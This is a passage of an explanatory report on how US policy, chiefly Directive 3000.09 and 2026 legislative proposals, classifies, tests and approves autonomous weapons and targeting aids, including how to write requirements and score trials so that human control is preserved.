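# Reliability Testing and Human Control Standards for Autonomous Weapons and Targeting Aids

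## The systems, the tests and the terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Targeting aids are software or sensors that detect, identify, rank or propose targets but don't release a weapon. Before a defence programme may field either, it has to show that the system works reliably enough for its task and that people keep the degree of control over the use of force that their government requires. Evidence of reliability comes mostly from trials and analysis, while evidence of control comes from the design of the operator's screen, the training course, the written limits on where and when the system may operate, and trials with real crews.

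The United States publishes its rules on autonomous weapons more fully than other states do. The central document is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and replaced with the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines or manually steered munitions. US policy prohibits neither developing nor employing lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although a number of news reports have suggested that it bans them. In June 2026 the President ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline passed in early September, but no new text seems to have come out by early December, so the 2023 definitions are still the ones to use.

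### One engagement from start to finish

In military writing, the "kill chain" is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. For example, a small drone might fly at night towards an air base that has a radar, a camera, recognition software and a gun.

1. Detect: the radar picks up an echo that stands out from the ground, the rain and the birds.
2. Track: software joins successive echoes into one moving object with a position, a speed and a heading.
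3. Identify: the camera turns to the object, and the recognition software assigns it to a class, such as "quadcopter" or "large bird".
4. Select: a person or a program picks this object out for attack.
5. Approve: a person with the authority to do so permits the attack.
6. Engage: the gun aims and fires.
7. Assess: the sensors look again, to see whether the drone is down or the gun needs to fire a second time.

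Much of the argument about autonomous weapons depends on the difference between identifying a target and selecting one, though the terms sound alike. The Department of Defense defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement". Software that labels an object a quadcopter has identified it, but nobody has yet marked it for attack. There may be good reason not to, since the quadcopter might belong to the base.

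An autonomous sensor detects and tracks objects, often does some of the identification, and takes the second look at the end. A targeting aid labels a tracked object, ranks it against others and proposes it to a person. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which began as an intelligence and targeting tool, is a targeting aid. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the deputy defence secretary made Maven a formal acquisition programme in March 2026.

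An ordinary weapon is used only at the engagement step, while an autonomous weapon also selects targets. A person still approves attacks by an autonomous weapon, but does so earlier, when activating it, and less specifically. For example, the person might approve attacks on any drones that come near a base that night, before any particular drone has appeared.

A targeting aid can't fire, but its errors can mislead the people who select and approve targets. If the software labels a surveyor's drone as an attack drone, they will be working from the wrong label unless they can check it independently. People also tend to accept a machine's output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Analysts at CSIS argue that software which fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and sets the time of a strike can itself select and engage targets in the directive's sense, and so ought to count as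 a weapon.

### Semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Nearly everything else can be automatic, including finding, tracking, identifying and prioritizing potential targets, timing the shot, and steering the weapon to the target on its final approach. A specific target group must be a particular one, such as one formation of tanks, rather than a class, such as all tanks of a given model.

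Homing missiles are the familiar example of semi-autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, compares the category to today's precision-guided weapons and cites the AIM-120 air-to-air missile as a case where an accountable person authorises the use of force. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it likely that the seeker will have only the operator's chosen targets in view when it switches on. Inspecting a missile is therefore not enough to classify it, since the category depends partly on the procedures crews follow.

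An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets by itself, but it is designed so that an operator can intervene to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has malfunctioned. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships at close range, can work this way. Normally a person controls it directly. When more threats arrive than a person can track, Horowitz explains, the operator can switch it to an automatic mode that engages them faster than any human could. The crew then monitors the gun and switches it back if necessary, but has little time to do this when a missile is approaching.

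Autonomous weapons include operator-supervised weapons as well as those designed so that an operator cannot intervene after activation. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, detects, attacks and destroys enemy radars. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The case looks fairly strong, because the person who launches a Harpy chooses a class of target and the drone finds the particular radar.

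Newer examples rest on weaker evidence. Just Security relies on Ukrainian intelligence for its claim that Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, is autonomous. The CSIS account is inconsistent, stating in one passage that nobody has yet fielded end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia is closest, and in a later one that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

### Human in the loop and human on the loop

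Outside the directive, people more often talk about a human being "in the loop" or "on the loop". A human in the loop must approve an engagement before it happens, while a human on the loop supervises a system that acts unless stopped. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) used "human in the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous weapons, including fire-and-forget missiles.

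Those missiles show why the match is only rough. A person approves the launch, so there is a human in the loop at that point, but afterwards there may be nobody who can intervene. Horowitz's main complaint about loop language is that it implies continuous oversight that even existing conventional weapons lack. He adds that "human in the loop" means different things at different levels of command. Because somebody always authorises the mission, an official can truthfully say that a weapon that picks its own targets has a human in the loop at the level of the operation.

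Official usage hasn't settled either. Bloomberg reporters saw unpublished US targeting doctrine from April 2026, and their story, carried as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes its contrast between "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, and future systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". Initiating is a stricter test than approving. An operator who accepts a target that software has proposed is in the loop on the usual definition, yet it was the software that started things off. In the same story a Pentagon official insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. (Phalanx, presumably, doesn't count as AI.)

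A weapon's design can also differ from how it is used. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts that person in the loop. The drone can do more on its own than its users reportedly allow. The Pentagon's categories fit such cases somewhat better than the loop terms do, because the Pentagon defines a semi-autonomous weapon by how its makers and users intend it to work.

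The directive requires neither arrangement. It does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", and Horowitz confirms that the omission was intentional. It does require that both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) takes this to mean that humans must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. Under that reading, a human need not approve each attack.

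### Reliability, accuracy, safety and control

People who disagree about whether a system "works" are often talking about different properties. Hardware reliability is the probability that the equipment performs its function without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. The White House memorandum defines reliability in nearly the same way but omits the probability, describing it as performing as required, "without failure, under given conditions". Recognition accuracy is how often the software labels objects correctly. The software can make two separate errors, missing real targets and flagging things that aren't targets.

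A sensor can run for a thousand hours without a fault and still misidentify targets, and its maintenance log would not show those errors. In an invented but plausible example, a sensor views 2,000 vehicles in that time, of which 40 are military, and labels 95% of each kind correctly. It finds 38 of the 40 military vehicles but also flags 98 civilian ones as military, so 98 of its 136 alerts, or 72%, are wrong.

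System safety concerns accidental harm, such as when a round goes off in storage, a gun swings towards its own crew or an intruder takes over the controls. A weapon with flawless target recognition can still be unsafe in all of these ways. A weapon that never fires can be very safe but is useless, so the Department of Defense defines the goal as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator didn't mean to attack. The US definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

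Human control means that people can direct the system and stop it. The White House calls this controllability, the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Monitoring outcomes is probably the hard part. An operator can have a stop button that works every time but be unable to tell that the truck on the screen is an ambulance. The button would pass an engineer's test, but the operator would still lack the control needed to protect the people in the ambulance.

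The central problem is that testing measures how often a system errs only in conditions that the testers thought of and could reproduce, and war brings other conditions. Even the measured error rates have a statistical margin. The White House memorandum calls for robustness, which means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions", but nobody can run a trial of a situation that nobody has foreseen. Human control has to deal with the rest. A commander keeps the system away from places where it hasn't proved reliable, and an operator, where there is one, stops it when it goes wrong. Their ability to do this also needs testing. The operator may have only seconds to act, and may see only data from the same sensor that misled the system. If so, the human check is weak in the same situations that the trials left out.

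### Who does the work

Several offices share responsibility for the evidence. The American arrangement in the table comes mainly from the Department of Defense directive.

| Role | Job | In the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Programme office | Turns the users' need into a requirement and manages the design | Sits in a military service, the special operations command or a defence agency |
| Developmental tester | Looks for faults during design and checks the system against its specification | The under secretary for research and engineering oversees this testing |
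| Operational tester | Gives the system to typical users in realistic conditions, to judge whether it is fit for combat | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards and approves test plans for major programmes |
| Safety board | Looks for hazards to crews, bystanders and equipment | The services run weapons safety reviews |
| Legal reviewer | Examines whether the weapon, or its expected use, would break the law | The services arrange the review, and the Pentagon's general counsel coordinates it when senior officials must approve the weapon |
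| Approving official | Decides whether development or fielding may go ahead | For certain autonomous weapons, three senior officials must agree at each stage |
| Commander | Authorises use and keeps it within what the testing and approval covered | Combatant commanders carry this duty |
| Operator | Runs the system and, depending on the design, selects targets or stops engagements | The services certify the operator's training |

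Responsibility for some of these jobs is changing. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a combatant command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names the Pentagon's new manager for unmanned systems as the office to watch for development testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Having one organisation test and deploy systems should save time, but the people who judge whether a system is ready will work alongside the people who want to deploy it.

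Two days earlier Hegseth had signed a memorandum on counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, once a system has passed a safety review for a given use, a service can't repeat the review unless an important change has introduced a new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. Passive sensors will not face extensive legal review, because they aren't weapons. That is reasonable for a microphone that detects propeller noise, but less clearly so for a sensor whose labels determine what a gun shoots at.

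None of the eight roles is mainly responsible for monitoring the system after fielding. The directive gives that duty to the service that owns the weapon, which must notice when a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more testing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects about their practices. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage, so the survey can't establish how common any gap is.

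## Classifying the system and finding the approvals it needs

A programme office has to classify its system early, because the category determines who must approve it. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, many weapons with autonomous functions need only the approvals that any new weapon needs. The rest also need senior review, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding. The office must therefore determine whether the directive applies to its system and, if so, whether the system fits one of four exemptions.

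### What the directive requires of every weapon it covers

The directive applies from design through testing to use in combat. It covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, and guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance and anything that isn't a weapon system, as well as the unarmed platforms, cyber tools, mines and manually steered munitions already mentioned.

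The same basic requirements apply to every weapon in scope, whether or not it needs senior review. The military service must check the hardware and software, run realistic developmental and operational tests, and look for unexpected behaviour. The weapon must work against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. It must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the display, see the system's status and switch functions on and off.

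Weapons that use AI need another test to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. After the initial operational test, any change to a weapon requires more testing to show that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features. These requirements still apply if a service chooses a faster acquisition route.

The directive sets no numerical pass mark. It requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will behave as described, whereas the Department of Defense's 2012 version stated that they would "ensure" it. The newer wording is more realistic, since no series of trials can ensure how a weapon will behave in a war, but someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

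### Which weapons are exempt from senior review

The 2023 text exempts four categories, defined by how the weapon's makers and users intend to employ it:

1. Semi-autonomous weapon systems with no mode in which they are meant to function as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets in local defence, to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. They must be protecting either a fixed installation with personnel or a platform with people on board. Networked defence counts in both cases, so the weapon need not stand at the installation it protects.
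3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select and engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operational deployment.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets, in accordance with the Pentagon's separate directive on non-lethal weapons. Some kinds of electronic jamming are an example.

A saturation attack uses so many weapons that it threatens to overwhelm the defence. "Materiel" means equipment as opposed to people, but equipment can have people inside. The exemptions are not limited to unoccupied targets, so a ship's gun that shoots down a piloted aircraft seems to qualify.

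The 2012 exemption for defensive weapons was narrower. It covered only installations and platforms with people in them, and it barred the weapon from "selecting humans as targets". The limit to materiel targets now largely replaces that ban. The third exemption and the mention of networked defence are new. The original idea was presumably to accept less human control over each shot when the lives of a crew were at stake. A supervised gun protecting an uncrewed boat can now have the same exemption.

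These exemptions depend on how a weapon is used as well as on its hardware. A supervised gun that guards an air base against drones needs no senior review, but the same gun would need one if a service planned to mount it on a vehicle and send it out to hunt enemy trucks. Commanders need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary acquisition approvals, and the programme should document why the exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding.

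A weapon can also avoid a new review if an earlier approval covers it. A variant is not covered when its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that they fall outside that approval. The directive sets no threshold for "substantially", which makes the rule hard to apply to recognition software that its makers retrain every few months.

### What the senior officials must verify

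The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them before fielding. In 2012, the under secretary for policy, a single acquisition and technology chief, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs handled both stages.

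For the largest programmes, formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B. Other programmes enter it after the preliminary design review, once their technology has matured. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, not for tests, exercises or experiments. A prototype a service sends to war therefore counts as fielded, even if only a few copies exist.

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
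|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | The system, its procedures and its training have demonstrably allowed them to |
| Time, area and other limits | The weapon's design keeps engagements within them, or makes it break off or ask the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that aren't targets | The design and the concept for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
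| Safety and security | The design minimises the probability and consequences of failures | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability, effectiveness and suitability in realistic conditions | Tests assess these qualities and show that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct faults |
| Operators | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training, and the display and controls are clear to them |
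| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Pentagon's principles on AI | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a review |

The officials see mostly plans at the earlier stage and evidence at the later one. Limits on time and area, and the risk to bystanders, are on the earlier list but not the later one. They remain general duties, and the tests before fielding would presumably cover them, but nobody has to verify them specifically at that point. The fielding list also requires tests that "assess" reliability, in keeping with the harm an unintended engagement could do, but it sets no minimum result. Approval depends on how three officials judge the evidence, and they could reasonably disagree about the same test report.

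A working group supports the senior reviewers, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI and testing offices and the Joint Staff. When a service asks, the group also advises on whether a particular weapon needs senior review. The Pentagon created the group in 2023 and also added the review items on area limits, risk to non-targets, monitoring and rapid reprogramming. The later text therefore requires more evidence for weapons that reach review, although it exempts more weapons from review.

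### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any one of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The Department of Defense's 2012 wording named its three officials together, which suggests a joint request. It also did not allow a waiver of the legal review, an exception that the 2023 waiver clause does not include.

The deputy secretary can waive only the requirement for senior officials to review the weapon. The duties to test it and to carry out a legal review are set out elsewhere in the directive and still apply. Under a waiver, a service would therefore be vouching for its own tests and legal review. The directive doesn't set an expiry date for waivers or require the department to publish them, so a waiver could outlast the emergency that justified it.

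### Three classifications worked through

The directive includes a flowchart of four questions that roughly match the four exemptions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary acquisition process. The questions are easy to answer for a torpedo or a ship's defensive gun, but harder for small drones.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles until its operator finds something to attack. Suppose the operator picks out one tank on the video feed and orders the attack, then jamming cuts the link and the munition steers itself into the tank. The munition needs no senior review, provided that it has no other mode in which it chooses targets, because an operator selected the individual target and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon permits automatic tracking and homing.

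Classification is harder if the tank drives behind a barn and the seeker locks on to a different tank on the other side. If the designers meant the munition to stay with the original tank, this is a failure, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous. If they programmed it to lock on to any tank it can find after losing the first, it selects targets itself and is an autonomous weapon. The 2012 text required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, when communications failed, they would not pick targets that no operator had selected. The 2023 text omits this rule. The definitions lead to the same classification without it, but testers no longer have an explicit rule to test against.

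Suppose next that an operator sends a swarm of twelve drones against a formation of ten tanks on a road. By the time the drones arrive twenty minutes later, the tanks have scattered and mixed with tanks from another unit. The formation was clearly a "specific target group" when the operator gave the order. The directive doesn't settle whether a formation that has broken up is still a group, how long the operator's selection remains valid, or how the drones must distinguish the chosen tanks from the others.

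The answer probably depends on how the drones find the tanks. If sensors have tracked each of the ten tanks since the order, the swarm is attacking targets that an operator selected, and dividing them among the drones seems to be a task that software is allowed to do. If the drones search for anything that matches the tank's model, they are attacking a class of target. In that case the swarm is autonomous, and it needs senior review because an attack on a tank formation fits none of the defensive exemptions.

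In a design between these two, the drones might estimate how far the tanks could have gone and attack any tanks they find within that distance. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can cover 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so the search area could be a circle of more than 300 square kilometres. An operator who picked ten tanks on a road can hardly be said to have selected every tank in an area that size. A cautious programme office would set the drones to break off or ask the operator again after a short time, and take the question to the working group before formal development.

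The remaining case is a drone that can find and attack targets alone, but which its service plans to field with an operator approving each attack. It seems to fit two definitions, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do and a semi-autonomous weapon by what its makers and users intend. The flowchart exempts a weapon from senior review if its only intended use is semi-autonomous, but the directive expressly requires that review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes.

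Whether the drone needs review depends on what the developer has done with its autonomous mode. If the service keeps the mode as an option for crews to train on, the drone needs review even if current orders forbid using the mode. If the developer has removed or locked the mode, and the programme has documented that only semi-autonomous use is intended, the drone is exempt. The two versions might differ by a single software setting. A unit that keeps losing its links to jamming would have a strong reason to change that setting, but under the directive it would need specific approval first.

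### Why a targeting aid can fall outside the directive

Software that ranks targets on a headquarters screen, with no weapon attached, is arguably not a weapon system. The 2023 directive expressly excludes such systems, though the 2012 version did not. Both versions exclude unarmed platforms, such as a drone that carries only cameras. The directive's rules on testing and display design therefore don't apply to the software or the drone, and neither needs senior review.

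The directive covers the same software inside a weapon, because it lists presenting potential targets to an operator among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. The directive could therefore apply to a ranking program in a gun's control computer but not in a headquarters, although a wrong label can get the same people killed in either place. The boundary depends on the definition of "weapon system", which the directive leaves to the Pentagon's general dictionary. CSIS argues that some targeting software should count as a weapon, which would bring that software under the directive.

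The gap is likely to become more important. According to NDTV, the Pentagon announced in June 2026 that it would field AI tools for battle management and targeting, including a network of AI agents. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised that human judgment would stay at the centre of every targeting decision. If those tools are not weapon systems, the directive does not enforce that promise. The White House memorandum of June 2026 still requires testing and evaluation for AI across the national security agencies, and the Pentagon's AI principles cover all its AI. But neither requires three senior officials to approve a targeting aid before anyone uses it.

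### How often officials have used the review

In 2019, seven years after the directive created the senior review, a Pentagon official said that no weapon had yet needed it. No later count seems to be public. This may be because the weapons in service were mostly homing missiles and defensive guns, which the exemptions cover. Programmes may also have described their intentions in ways that kept their weapons classified as semi-autonomous. The documents that justify each exemption could show which explanation is right, but the directive doesn't require the department to publish them.

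Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against weapons that attack without meaningful human control, initially treated the 2012 directive as a de facto moratorium. It objected that the moratorium was temporary and could be waived by senior officials. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, sees the directive as a process for scrutinising new kinds of weapon, not a ban.

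Scharre has the better case on the wording, since neither version rules out any class of autonomous weapon and reviewers may approve any system that meets the criteria on their list. But the wording also supports much of the Human Rights Watch complaint, because the strength of the safeguard depends on the judgement of the officials who apply it. Pentagon officials reply that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Yet according to NDTV, the targeting doctrine seen by Bloomberg also includes a warning that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". If it does, officials will have to use the review for a task it may never have been used for before.

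### Changes under way

The memorandum that ordered the directive updated within 90 days also requires the Pentagon to review it every year. The White House wants the update to support "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The update must also fit a wider policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI reliable, robust, controllable and steerable. "Steerable" means that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. The memorandum doesn't mention senior review, so an update could keep it, shorten it or drop it. Until a new text comes out, programmes must still follow the 2023 procedure.

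Congress may write parts of that procedure into law. On 8 June 2026, Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). In their announcement, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), the senators accuse the department of trying to blacklist AI companies that insisted on safeguards. Much of the bill copies the directive, including most of the two checklists and the testing duties. It differs in who decides, how long approval lasts and what is exempt.

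The under secretary for research and engineering would verify each system, before prototyping or formal development and again before fielding. The vice chairman would be consulted only before fielding, and the under secretary for policy would have no formal part. A verification would last three years, while under the directive an approval has no fixed term. The under secretary could temporarily waive an updated legal review for a system deployed in a real conflict or for a "compelling national interest". (The bill allows this "for longer than one year", which may be a drafting slip for "no longer".)

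The bill would extend the reviews to "artificial intelligence capabilities", and it refers to the judgment of analysts as well as commanders and operators. That suggests the sponsors had targeting aids in mind. But the exceptions include systems that are not weapon systems, so the bill might exempt those same aids. It also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment", defined by the risk to human life if the weapon fails. The reviews are the same for both levels.

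Some exceptions are broader than the directive's. Supervised weapons that select and engage materiel targets to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks would be exempt even if they were not defending a place with people in it. Another exception would cover a weapon that no human continuously monitors, provided the defense secretary reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous supervision. The secretary would then notify the congressional defense committees, and the exception would apply if none of them objected within 30 days.

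Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo on the bill that describes human oversight and a manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". The threshold in the text is a comparison, with no number. Good enough test results could then replace a supervising person. The comparison would be fair only if testers ran both weapons in the same conditions, including some hard enough to show what the human supervisor contributes. A trial in clear weather with no decoys would tend to make the supervisor look unnecessary.

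The bill also forbids using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, for monitoring people in the United States without legal authority, or for lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The scope of the last prohibition depends on what that phrase means.

Two days after the bill was introduced, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act that largely follows the bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft is more specific than the bill about control. Operators would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, which could reveal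 problems that trials had missed. But the draft makes the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for much of the testing, and the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, a phrase from the draft that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) also quotes. A separate bipartisan House bill seems stricter. It would bar autonomous weapons from carrying out intentionally lethal strikes without meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop, as its sponsors explain in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

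None of this appears to be law yet. The House passed its version of the authorisation act by 216 votes to 212 in July (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Committee leaders were still working on a joint text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, and Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described the talks as in their final stretch in early December. The autonomy provisions may well return if the negotiators drop them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January 2027.

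## Writing the performance requirement and defining failure

The Pentagon's directive sets no pass mark, so each programme has to write its own. Users tend to start with a wish, such as "find enemy rocket launchers before they fire". Nobody can test that without knowing what share of the launchers the system must find, how long before they fire, and in what weather. Engineers have to turn the wish into figures specific enough for a trial to show whether the system has missed them. The US Navy's *Reliability and Maintainability Engineering Guidebook* (Glenn, Dube and colleagues, 2022) treats this translation as a basic task of reliability engineers, and notes for programme managers that federal law calls for clearly defined, measurable reliability requirements in contracts.

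### From a mission to a requirement

Writing the requirement starts with a mission profile, which describes what the system will do on a typical mission, for how long and in what surroundings. Engineers combine the profile with a definition of failure and an estimate of how heavily units will use the system, according to *Reliability & Maintainability (R&M) Engineering*, guidance from DAU, the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff.

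A hypothetical surveillance drone uses recognition software to look for mobile rocket launchers among ordinary lorries and reports each sighting to a headquarters. Its profile might be six-hour flights by day and night, over farmland and small towns, in dry weather or rain, against an enemy who uses decoys and jamming. The requirement might be that, in those conditions and at a single software setting, the drone reports at least 90% of the launchers that stay in view for five minutes, each within a minute of its coming into view, and raises no more than one false alarm per ten flying hours.

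The requirement doesn't mention AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises against writing AI into a requirement, because using it is a design choice. The guidebook also asks testers to check early that they can afford to test what the users want. Small changes in conditions can greatly change what recognition software does, so a long list of conditions is expensive to test. Five pairs of conditions (day or night, farmland or towns, dry weather or rain, decoys or none, and jamming or none) make 32 combinations. Shortening the list leaves the programme with evidence for fewer of the places where commanders may want to send the drone.

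DAU's *Test and Evaluation Master Plan (TEMP)* explains that the test plan must record the requirements, the reasons for them, and the measures the testers will use. The tests should push the system at least to the limits of its mission profile, and for some systems beyond. If the plan records that the one-minute limit came from how quickly a launcher can fire and leave, the programme is less likely to relax it to two minutes because the software is slow.

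The directive's requirement for human control, "appropriate levels of human judgment", also has to become a testable hypothesis, as the Department of Defense guidebook puts it. The hypothesis could be that, in at least a stated share of test runs, trained operators cancel an attack on a mislabelled vehicle while the weapon can still turn away. The guidebook acknowledges that measures for the Pentagon's broader AI principles are not well established.

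### What counts as one trial

A success rate means little unless the programme defines what counts as one trial. For a missile, one trial is usually one launch. A defensive gun might face one drone or a raid of twenty. If it shoots down nineteen of the twenty and the last one hits the fuel store, it scores 95% if each drone counts as a trial, but zero if the whole raid is one trial and any hit counts as failure.

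Recognition software raises the problem in a less obvious way. If it examines the video once a second, a launcher that stays in view for five minutes gives it 300 chances. Software that recognises the launcher in only three of those images has succeeded 1% of the time per image, but 100% of the time per launcher. False alarms add up in the same way, so software that looks very accurate on single images can still mislabel a parked lorry at some point in five minutes. Developers often quote results per image, while commanders care about launchers found and lorries wrongly reported. The contract has to use one unit throughout, and for a weapon or targeting aid it should be the object or the engagement. (Nor are 300 looks at one lorry worth 300 separate trials, which matters when testers work out how many they need.)

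### How the scoring rule can decide the result

Reliability engineers call the written rules for deciding which events count as failures "failure definitions and scoring criteria". Glenn and colleagues list them among the activities that improve a design during development. For a pump or an engine, the rules mostly separate serious breakdowns from trivial ones. Under some military scoring rules, a malfunction doesn't count as a reliability failure if the crew is authorised and able to fix it within five minutes, and doubtful cases go to a conference of users, developers and testers.

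That is sensible for a jammed ammunition feed but works badly for a wrong label, because a strike may follow within the five minutes and the crew may never learn that anything malfunctioned.

In an invented trial of the drone, testers present 100 objects and require 90 successes. The drone handles 85 correctly and in time, and clearly fails on 3. In the other 12 cases, it reports 6 decoys as launchers, reports 4 real launchers after the one-minute limit, and freezes twice until an operator restarts it. The same recordings can produce a pass or a fail, depending on how these 12 cases are counted. The drone scores 97% and passes if they all count as successes, but scores 85% and fails if they count as failures. If the programme excludes them as invalid trials, the drone scores 85 out of 88, or about 97%, and passes.

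Whether a reported decoy counts as a failure depends on what the software was supposed to do. The report is correct if the software only had to find launcher-shaped objects for an analyst to examine, but it is an error, and could waste a missile, if the software had to identify which objects are launchers. A good rule scores both functions, so that the decoy counts as a correct detection and a wrong identification. The requirement also needs to define when timing starts and stops, so that testers can tell which reports are late. A developer would like to start timing when the software first receives a usable image, but a commander would start when the launcher comes into view and stop when the report reaches the screen.

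Refusals are harder to score because they can be both mission failures and safety successes. The directive requires a weapon to break off an engagement that it can't keep within its limits, but the target then escapes. If the scoring rules record only the failure, the developer has an incentive to build a weapon that breaks off less often, even when it should. Mission failures and unintended engagements therefore need separate counts and limits.

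Operators' mistakes raise a similar question. If a weapon depends on human control, excluding "user error" from its test results would remove some of the most useful evidence. A developer can fairly object to a lower score because an operator misread a screen, but the screen's design is the developer's responsibility and may have contributed to the mistake. Testers should also record a wrong label as a software failure even when an alert operator catches it.

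The programme should settle these rules before the acceptance trial, because once the results are in, everyone can see which interpretation helps them. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington research institute CNAS, recommends revising measures repeatedly with testers and operators because technical scores may not reflect performance in the field. This is in some tension with settling the rules early, but a programme can do both by revising its measures during development and freezing them before operational testing.

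### Counting recognition errors

The basic evidence for recognition is a table of four counts. In this invented example, the drone sees 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers, over 100 hours.

| | Software reports a launcher | Software doesn't report one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launchers | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other vehicles | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

- **Probability of detection** is the share of real targets that the software reports, here 95 out of 100, or 95%. Software engineers call it recall.
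- **The false-positive rate** is the share of other objects that it wrongly reports, here 495 out of 9,900, or 5%.
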